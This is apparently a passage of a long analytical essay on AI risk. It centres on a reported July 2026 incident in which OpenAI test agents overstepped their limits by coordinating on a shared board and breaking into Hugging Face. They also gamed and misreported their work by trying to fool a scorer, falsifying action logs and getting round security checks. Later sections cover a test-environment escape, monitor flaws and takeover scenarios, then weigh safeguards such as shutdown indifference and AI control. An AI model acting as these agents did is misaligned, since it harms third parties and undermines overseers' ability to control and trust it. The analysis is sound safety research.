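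A 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues tested agents in more realistic scenarios and found low rates of self-preservation, resource acquisition and attempts to protect a goal. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the results depended strongly on short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act more independently. Hopman's team was looking for covert pursuit of goals that nobody had assigned, while the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices* includes open shortcuts in an assigned task, so the rates aren't comparable.

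This sensitivity to the prompt is only partly reassuring. An employer who wants an agent to show initiative may well add similar encouragement without thinking about shutdown. If the agent resists its supervisors to protect its task, the instrumental-convergence account would describe its behavior, and the sociotechnical account would help explain why the employer set it up that way.

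## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under both explanations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. Two reports published on 26 August give the fullest accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), produced on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examines the agents' conduct. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also covers the months before the attack and the company's response. It describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization.

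### Impossible tasks and a message board

On 7 July OpenAI restarted its runs of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent must retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program using only the weakness the task specifies. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough budget to run for days, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

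Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness cannot be used to reach the flag in 30% to 40% of cases. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

The agents were supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked others for help through a shared internal service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on that service. OpenAI's controls had failed to keep the agents isolated and, in places, to keep an accurate record of what they did.

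Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They held back from using it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set it up, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

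The attack grew out of that effort. The agents targeted Hugging Face in case it held records of earlier test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, and they got into its systems on 11 July. Early the next day, many of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

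IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

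OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face's investigators believed the same. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of them wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
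| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| General interest in shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting or replacing the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the argument METR and Redwood gave Fortune for the investigators' conclusion: the agents could already generate the answer to any task, so they had little need to steal one.

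### Six days on site

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which they estimate cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. That is unusually good access to an incident at a private company. But nearly everything known about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to why a model acts.

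The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from the last week. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it cut some detail about how the main model was trained. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they mention, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They acknowledge that some of their decisions about the text were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

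The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. Even a basic fact could take weeks to establish. For example, until their third visit, the investigators thought a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent.

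### Different tasks, the same means

The instrumental-convergence account explains much of this. Each agent had its own target program, but hundreds of them sought internet access, login details, information about the scorer and help from other agents. None of these was part of any task. Hugging Face mattered to the agents only as a place where they might find something useful, and they showed no sign of wanting to harm it. This is close to Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates the digits of pi and is dangerous to people because it is indifferent to them.

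The 700 cases are not separate confirmations, though. The agents had different targets but the same kind of goal, a pass from the same scorer. Nearly all of them ran on one model, and they read one another's messages. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, often soon after they arrived, so many may just have followed the others.

Earlier episodes at OpenAI are better evidence that different goals lead to the same means. In May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to get around the block on internet access because it could not open files it needed. Another left a note asking other agents for a missing file of protein data that it needed. A third, unable to give a social media post the time its task required, took control of its machine to change the time. These tasks have little in common, but each agent sought access or help it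 had not been given.

Training complicates this evidence. The agent that changed the time of the post was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. By July, the agents may have sought access out of habit, without working out how it would help them. Wijk and colleagues report that many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

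A defender of the instrumental-convergence account could answer that the habit formed because access is useful for so many tasks. That seems right, and it makes the account more realistic, since the agent no longer has to reason everything out. But it also weakens the prediction. If the behavior came from a reason that follows from having almost any goal, it should keep coming back, but training can remove a habit that rewards have built up.

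### Agents that ended their own runs

According to Bostrom, an agent with unfinished work has a reason to keep going, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help others learn how to cheat. Several crashed or ended their runs this way. Others urged one agent to sacrifice the very large budget it had left, and it agreed after concluding that its own prospects were close to zero anyway.

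The agent's poor chance of passing explains why it had little to lose by ending its run, but not why it did so. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and ending its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it cares only about its own score, ending its run loses it 0.05 expected passes and gains it nothing. It would have no reason to end its run even if it had no chance of passing. If it cares about the total number of passes, it gives up 0.05 expected passes to gain 3, so ending its run is clearly better.

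A goal held by the group would therefore explain the sacrifices. Similarly, the recommender whose objective counted visits under any successor had no reason to protect itself from an equally good replacement. Instrumental convergence would then apply to the group, so we would expect it to try to preserve its knowledge and its members' ability to act. There are signs that it did. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer later directed much of the work. When a risky experiment permanently ended one agent's run, other agents warned everyone not to repeat it.

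However, we infer the group goal only from what the agents did, and it does not fit all of them. One agent dropped an experiment it had planned for the others' benefit because the risk to its own task was too high. Another promised to sacrifice its run, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in under pressure. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

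The agents' training may explain their behaviour more simply. OpenAI had taught its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official tool, and it thinks the agents carried this behaviour over to the message board. An agent used to cooperating might treat a request from another agent much like an instruction. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having one agent ask another to make a sacrifice that would help nobody. An agent with a group goal should refuse, while one that had only learned to cooperate might agree. Nobody has reported such a test on this model.

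### Hiding from the scorer

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. In the reasoning they saw, the aim was always to deceive the automated scorer.

The agents worked around automated security checks, and a few gave misleading descriptions of what they had put on Hugging Face's systems, but they rarely wrote about avoiding human attention. The instrumental-convergence account would lead us to expect more concern about people noticing, since people at OpenAI could have stopped the whole effort.

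The agents may not have thought of people as an obstacle, since they were running in an automated test with no user, and one that found evidence of the breach noted that there was nobody to notify. If so, they hid from the only overseer they expected to meet. A similar agent that expected human reviewers might hide from them too. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns a different situation and the transcripts do not confirm it.

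### A test that OpenAI restarted

The sociotechnical account starts earlier, with the people who built and ran the test. The score depended on the flag and did not count damage to outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, an opinion piece, lists this omission and tasks that are hard or impossible to complete honestly among the conditions that make such hacking more likely. OpenAI also had supposedly isolated agents share a service through which they could notice one another.

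OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity disabled the shared service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers handling incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

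OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate knowing what to look for.

OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the instructions and software around a model affect its behavior. When OpenAI gave models those used in its commercial products, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The results are preliminary, but the effect of impossible tasks is easier to accept because it matches *Instrumental Choices*, where agents broke rules far more often once the permitted route was blocked.

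Persistence was part of the problem, because the longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to use the message board. This could happen even if agents don't become less scrupulous over time, since a longer run gives them more opportunities to do something dangerous. If an agent has a 2% chance of coming across the board in any hour, it has an 18% chance of finding it within 10 hours and a 64% chance within 50.

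### Whether commercial haste played a part

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and dismissing talk of rogue AI as science fiction. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

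The complaint adds to the August reports. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are losses of control reported by the company, not 80 confirmed attacks. In one case, on 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped its test environment after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected this within minutes but did not stop the run for another two hours.

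No court has ruled on any of this. If the September allegation is true, it supports the sociotechnical account's emphasis on oversight, because an alarm is of limited use if no one acts on it. Haste is harder to establish. Restarting the test within two days of a serious compromise looks rushed, but the staff may have thought they had fixed the problem. The outside investigators were not asked to examine the company's decisions, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes. So far, there is good evidence of weak oversight but much less evidence of its cause.

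### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

The sociotechnical account has more trouble explaining what the agents understood. A rent-setting program does not understand what a tenant is, but these agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether attacking it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to use email login details, found on a system the agents had broken into, to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The agent that had proposed the plan backed down. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the few transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, it did not do so.

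The agents also planned together for days. A single agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed parts of the work on. They divided the attack into specialities and developed rules for vetoing one another's actions. Faulty tasks and weak monitoring explain why the agents had a motive and an opportunity, but explaining how they acted on these also requires taking into account their ability to plan, persuade one another and learn from one another.

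The agents' mistake about the scorer is a further problem for a simple version of the sociotechnical account. If harm comes from what the score leaves out, scoring it should help. The instructions specified a method, and the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had used it, so they tried to defeat the check. If they had known that only the flag counted, many would probably have cheated on the first day without attacking Hugging Face.

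A more careful version of the sociotechnical account still holds despite this objection. The tasks were still impossible, so a stricter check could not have produced honest passes, and system-safety engineers would not rely on a score alone. But they would have to assume that the agents may work against a safeguard, a danger that has always been part of the instrumental-convergence account.

### How close it came to a takeover

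Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in an essay published the same week. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by early 2027 leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, though not yet to take over the world. Such an operation might disable the systems meant to detect it, win over newer models, and gain control of the company as people handed it more work. If governments and armies had also come to depend on those models, it could then seize power by force.

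The 50% describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and is not a probability. Nobody knows how much further a takeover would require. Cotra accepts that these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy, but she thinks they easily could have been stealthy if they had set out to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the system was trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. Before the METR findings came out, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, had similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In November, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the probability of an existential catastrophe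 from AI at close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal estimate and that the investigation does not measure that probability.

The reply fairly describes most of what the agents wrote, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because Omohundro's chess robot was also just trying to win at chess. The reply does suggest a possible limit. If the agents wanted only to pass the test, their plans should end when the test does, and a takeover would need an aim that lasts much longer.

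However, access can last longer than the goal it was gained for. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. They did not need to share a long-term plan with the earlier agents. A series of agents, each pursuing only its own task, could build up more access this way than any of them set out to get.

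## Which safeguards each account recommends, and where they conflict

Several changes might have prevented the July attack. Someone who accepts the sociotechnical account would start by removing the impossible tasks and making sure staff acted on alarms, while someone who accepts the instrumental-convergence account would start with stronger isolation and agents that stop when told to. A company can adopt all four measures together, but some other safeguards against the danger in one account worsen the danger in the other.

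### Making the company count what the objective omits

In an impact assessment, a developer or customer studies a system's likely effects before deploying it. Before selling rent-setting software in a new city, for example, the supplier would list the people the software might affect and the outcomes to avoid, such as most buildings in a neighbourhood following the same program. It would also decide what to measure for early warning of those outcomes. The assessment may change nothing unless somebody has the authority to delay the launch.

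Affected people can often spot omissions that engineers miss. A tenants' group might notice apartments standing empty while rents rise, months before anyone publishes figures. The Houston doctors had more power because they could refuse to use the system. But consultation can't produce an objective that suits everyone. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used results from collective choice theory to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. People who lose the argument about the objective therefore still need legal protection from its effects.

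A company can also measure outcomes that its objective leaves out, such as flattery, which OpenAI failed to measure in 2025. If it adds that measurement to the system's reward, it creates another proxy. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as a model was trained harder on a proxy, its performance on the standard the proxy stood for first improved, then got worse. It is safer to reward some measurements and use others only as checks.

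Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, who worry about misaligned agents, give similar advice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They warn that if developers train a model against its monitor, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

Liability changes a company's incentives. Suppose a feature earns the company $10 million and does $30 million of damage to others. If courts make the company pay in full one time in four, its expected bill is $7.5 million, so the feature is still profitable. It stops being profitable once the chance of paying exceeds one in three. Competition law can work the same way when the harm comes from companies acting together, as the tenants allege in the RealPage case.

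Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful technology. Liability is also a poor deterrent to disasters that cost more than the company is worth. A company with $1 billion to lose has no more financial reason to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster than a billion-dollar one.

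Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on resilience, which means preparing society so that shocks do less damage. They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, transparency and technical expertise in government
- direct precautions, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
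- spreading power over AI, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

They expect the first three groups of safeguards to help regardless of what AI turns out to be. They admit that spreading power could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

Elliott Thornley has studied how to design an agent that accepts shutdown. In a theorem published in 2024, he considers an agent that can press its own off switch, leave it alone or try to stop anyone pressing it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the switch. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen while it runs to what it expects after shutdown, and will press the switch itself if its preference is the reverse.

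Thornley's solution is to give the agent no preference either way, like the scientist who could not rank Lisbon against Nairobi. The agent would rank two outcomes only if they involved runs of the same length. It would do its best within any given length, but would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2026. They trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds, where pressing a button extended the run. The training favoured agents that varied the length of their runs. The agents learned to choose the available lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in a run of each length.

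Thorstad objects that this indifference can substantially lower an agent's score. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 2. An ordinary agent always extends its run and collects 2 coins, while an indifferent one averages 1.5. If the long run offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5. He calls this loss a "safety tax". With two possible lengths, the indifferent agent keeps at least half of the best score, but with ten it might keep only about a tenth. The loss would be much smaller if a person set the length of each run, because the agent would not choose it.

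Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to achieve as the theorem suggests, because a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can also tell an agent that continuing is riskier than it thought. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to an agent, and it estimates a 0.1% chance that continuing will cause a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 1,000 points. Continuing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth 10 − 50 = −40 points, so it stops.

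This works only if the agent assigns a large enough loss to the disaster. If the loss were only 100 points, continuing would still be worth 5 points after the request. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment without giving disasters so little weight. His dog, for example, doesn't always obey him, but it will not eat him. He similarly objects that Krakovna and Kramar, who argue that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations, treat every goal that fits the training as equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake, he argues, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

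These are good reasons to expect many agents to accept a clear request. Thornley's method is most useful for an agent whose training has failed badly, which is where Thorstad's reassurance is weakest. The method's value depends on how likely such a failure is, and the grid-world experiments can't measure that likelihood.

### Shorter plans and systems without goals

Another approach is to limit how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). In ordinary training, an agent can earn reward for an early step because of what it makes possible later. MONA bases the reward for each step only on its immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step is likely to be.

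In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, because its program was then more likely to pass. MONA removed this incentive by not counting the program's later success in the reward for writing the tests.

MONA also addresses the sociotechnical worry that recommenders will steer users' tastes. A recommender rewarded only for the current week's visits would have no incentive to do this, but an overseer who wanted more visits could restore the incentive by approving of the steering. The method also reduces performance, since an agent gets no credit for a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good.

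Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with no goals. Their "Scientist AI", also from 2025, would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It could also guard a separate agent by blocking any proposed action that it estimates is too likely to do harm. The acceptable risk per action would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If the guard allows any action with a risk below 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes 10,000 actions just under that limit will do harm about ten times.

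A system without goals would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it could still cause the kind of harm the sociotechnical account describes. The program that underestimated Black patients' need for care had no goals and still caused this kind of harm.

Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Their main reason is that we may be unable to test such agents safely. A capable planner might recognise a test and behave well until it ended, or it might do damage during the test. The July attack makes damage during testing a more credible worry, though the agents involved were probably much less capable than those Cohen and colleagues had in mind. A ban would not address rent-setting software or other simple systems that already affect millions of people.

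### Limits, pauses and investigations

Both accounts favour limits on how long an agent runs and what it can access. They also favour staged release, in which a developer starts with a few users and adds more as results come in. These measures give people time to discover harms they had overlooked, and leave a badly behaved agent with fewer resources.

OpenAI went further in 2026 and paused training twice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under a new rule, when an alarm indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within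 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let the test continue after an alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

These measures did not prevent the September escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of agents attack its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

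In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

The September pause was clearly useful because it gave engineers time to find and repair faults. It is harder to judge whether 11 days was long enough, partly because the company that bore the cost of the delay also decided when to end it. Under the sociotechnical account, someone outside the company would therefore have a say in when training resumes.

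Outsiders can judge such decisions only if they hear about the incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the law may not always require a company to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting duty has important limits, and that incidents like the July attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. News coverage is a poor substitute for company reports. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the public AI Incident Database relies on news coverage, so it leaves out incidents that journalists don't cover.

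A report of an incident may not explain why it happened. The forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. The dispute over Palisade's shutdown experiment shows how much the explanation can depend on a single instruction.

On 28 July 2026, METR described how independent researchers could investigate such cases. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to find out what motivated an agent, whether it would have done something worse and which parts of its training encouraged the behaviour. They would need to run the model themselves, search its training data and interview staff. In the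 most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The investigators of the July attack had much less than this. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation* points out that they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and restricted. The commenter also objects that a report the company could redact is not independent. beSpacific (2026) notes in its copy of the report that OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the investigation's scope.

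METR's questions are mostly about the model. An accident investigator would also ask who restarted the test, what they knew and what they stood to lose by waiting. Answering these questions requires internal messages and candid interviews, which a company may be even less willing to provide than access to a model. The US board that investigated the Uber crash can legally demand evidence, but AI investigators still need the company to invite them.

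### A narrow objective or a broad one

On the sociotechnical account, a company should broaden its objective so that it leaves out less of what people care about. But a system with a broader objective has reason to influence more of people's lives. Suppose a recommender has three options, with effects on weekly visits and on a user's sleep:

| Option | Visits | Sleep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer her towards late-night quarrels | 12 | −5 | 7 |
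| Leave her tastes alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lock her phone at night without asking | 9 | +4 | 13 |

A program that counts only visits steers a user towards quarrels. One that gives equal weight to visits and sleep locks her phone, because its objective leaves out her freedom to decide when to use the phone. Adding that freedom to the objective would solve this problem, but the next omission might be harder to foresee.

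The company can avoid much of the conflict by judging the program on a broad range of outcomes while giving it few powers. If the program has no access to the phone's settings, its best option under the broader objective is to leave the user's tastes alone. Limiting its powers also makes the program easier to check. Großmann collects mathematical results showing that no general method can guarantee that every sufficiently complex system will behave well. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that guarantees may be possible for a narrow system, such as one restricted to a list of approved actions.

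A program with narrow powers has to wait for a person when it can't act on a problem itself. This delay matters little for a recommender, but it could matter a lot for a system that protects a power grid from attacks lasting a few seconds.

### Whom an obedient agent serves

An agent that always does what its operators want would avoid much of the danger described in the instrumental-convergence account, but it would also carry out their harmful plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the alignment dilemma.

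Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the size of the tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse depends on the method and the setting. In principle, developers could align a system without making misuse more likely, but they think many current techniques plausibly do make it more likely. They therefore emphasize good governance and "AI control", which means restricting and monitoring a system on the assumption that it may have bad goals. Such restrictions can guard against both misalignment and misuse. For example, a system that can't reach a bank's computers can't rob the bank, whether it is pursuing its own goals or following its operator's instructions.

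Researchers often use "corrigibility" to cover both stopping an agent and redirecting it, but separating the two helps because they can be misused in different ways. Someone who can only stop an agent can deprive people of its help, while someone who can change its goal can turn it against them. A designer could therefore let any one of three overseers stop the agent, but require all three to agree before anyone changes its goal. If each overseer independently has a 5% chance of acting maliciously, the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one does, and stops the agent for no good reason, is about 14%.

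This arrangement suits an agent that writes software, since an unnecessary stop wastes only a few hours, but it would be dangerous for one that runs a ventilator. The case for it also fails if the overseers all work for the same employer and can lose their jobs for refusing. The sociotechnical account therefore matters even when the agent obeys perfectly, because somebody has to choose the overseers.

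### Checks that come too late or look at too little

Companies have run many of their safety tests just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued, a year and a half before the July attack, that this is too late. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and an agent with unintended goals can do damage during training or internal use. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities earlier, forecasting them before training, and monitoring internal use. The attack supported this warning. Some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) observes.

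Testing a single model earlier would still miss harms that appear only when many people use it. A landlord's pricing program might look harmless in one building but raise rents once half the neighbourhood uses it. The usual form of staged release could miss this too. If a supplier gives the program to a random 5% of buildings, a neighbourhood of 20 buildings has one user on average, so coordination is unlikely to appear. Releasing it to every building in one small town would be a much better test, although the tenants there would bear the risk.

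The size of a deployment also matters for rare failures. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs. A trial of 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but a company that later sells a million runs a day should expect about ten failures daily. Monitoring therefore has to continue after release, and somebody has to be able to withdraw the system.

Google DeepMind's strategy shows how an organisation might divide up this work, with Shah and colleagues distinguishing four sources of severe harm. In misuse, a person directs the AI to do harm, while in misalignment the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Mistakes are harms the AI doesn't foresee. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, when correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

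They focus on misuse and misalignment, and expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe mistakes much less likely. They think structural risks often need separate solutions and new institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to create. They add that better alignment techniques would also help governments, because regulators could then require models to meet a chosen standard.

This limit is sensible for a technical paper but would be a poor one for a company. A developer may be the only organisation that knows how many competing landlords, banks or newspapers rely on the same model. It can't write competition law, but it could share those figures with the people who enforce it.

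### Goals to manage or goals to remove

*Instrumental Goals in Advanced AI Systems* (2025) argues that people should accept and manage an AI system's instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them. It draws on Aristotle's distinction between what follows from a thing's nature and what happens to it by accident. On this view, an advanced system tends to seek resources or preserve itself because of how it is made, so engineers cannot simply repair these tendencies as if they were faults.

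Some instrumental goals clearly can't be removed. An agent can't book a train without getting money and a ticket, so removing every such goal would make it useless. But that doesn't mean resistance to shutdown is equally unavoidable. A recommender whose objective also counts visits generated by any successor has no reason to resist an equally good replacement, and Anthropic's newer models stopped blackmailing people in its test after different training. Developers should therefore manage the instrumental goals a task requires and try to remove any tendency for the agent to act against the people overseeing it.

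Ordinary controls can limit the means available to an agent, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted services and passwords that expire when the task ends. Expiring passwords make it harder for later agents to inherit access, as some did at OpenAI on 19 July.

We already manage organisations in much the same way. Companies seek money and influence, and governments restrain them with taxes, audits and courts. This works reasonably well because a government can fine a company or jail its directors, but less well when the company has more influence over the government than the reverse. An agent that could outwit its overseers would pose a worse version of this problem, so management is a good policy only while the overseers remain stronger.

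### Many developers or few

Having only a few AI developers, whom governments can watch closely, helps if the main danger is an uncontrollable agent. But it also gives those companies more power over everyone else, which is a problem if the main danger is what people do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this conflict inescapable and doubt that a compromise would work.

They oppose policies that restrict who can have powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and falling costs make restrictions harder to enforce. Reliance on a few models also creates a shared weakness, as reliance on Microsoft Windows did when computer worms spread through it in the 2000s. They discuss ways to improve resilience without such restrictions in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, and ask why governments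 have been reluctant to pay for it.

For now, they recommend cautiously encouraging competition and open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently. That advice works better for competition than for open models, because a government can change a licensing rule but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If several companies sold access to closed models, people would depend less on any one company, and the models could still be withdrawn. This would ease the conflict but not end it, because power would still be concentrated in those companies.

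### What is worth doing if one account is wrong

Suppose one account turns out to describe a negligible danger. Some safeguards would still be useful, and others would lose most of their value or do harm:

| Safeguard | If instrumental convergence is a negligible danger | If sociotechnical harm is a negligible danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping essential services able to run without AI** | Protects against breakdowns and dependence on one supplier | Lets people switch off a dangerous system |
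| **Few powers, short runs and expiring access** | Limits the damage from mistakes and misuse | Limits what an agent can gather |
| **Independent investigation** | Uncovers careless management and bad incentives | Uncovers dangerous tendencies in a model |
| **Measuring omitted outcomes** | Keeps its main benefit | Has little value, except as a sign of unexpected behaviour |
| **Indifference to the length of a run** | Lowers performance for little gain | Keeps its main benefit |
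| **A ban on the most capable long-term planners** | Gives up useful work, though it may prevent some manipulation | Keeps its main benefit |
| **Open release of powerful models** | Spreads power and helps research | May spread a system that nobody can control |

Both accounts support keeping the ability to operate without AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which is about systems that escape human control, recommends making society able to withstand its own emergency measures. Officials might hesitate to shut down a data centre running a dangerous agent if hospitals and power companies depended on it. They could act sooner if those services had a tested backup, which would also help after a storm or a supplier's bankruptcy.

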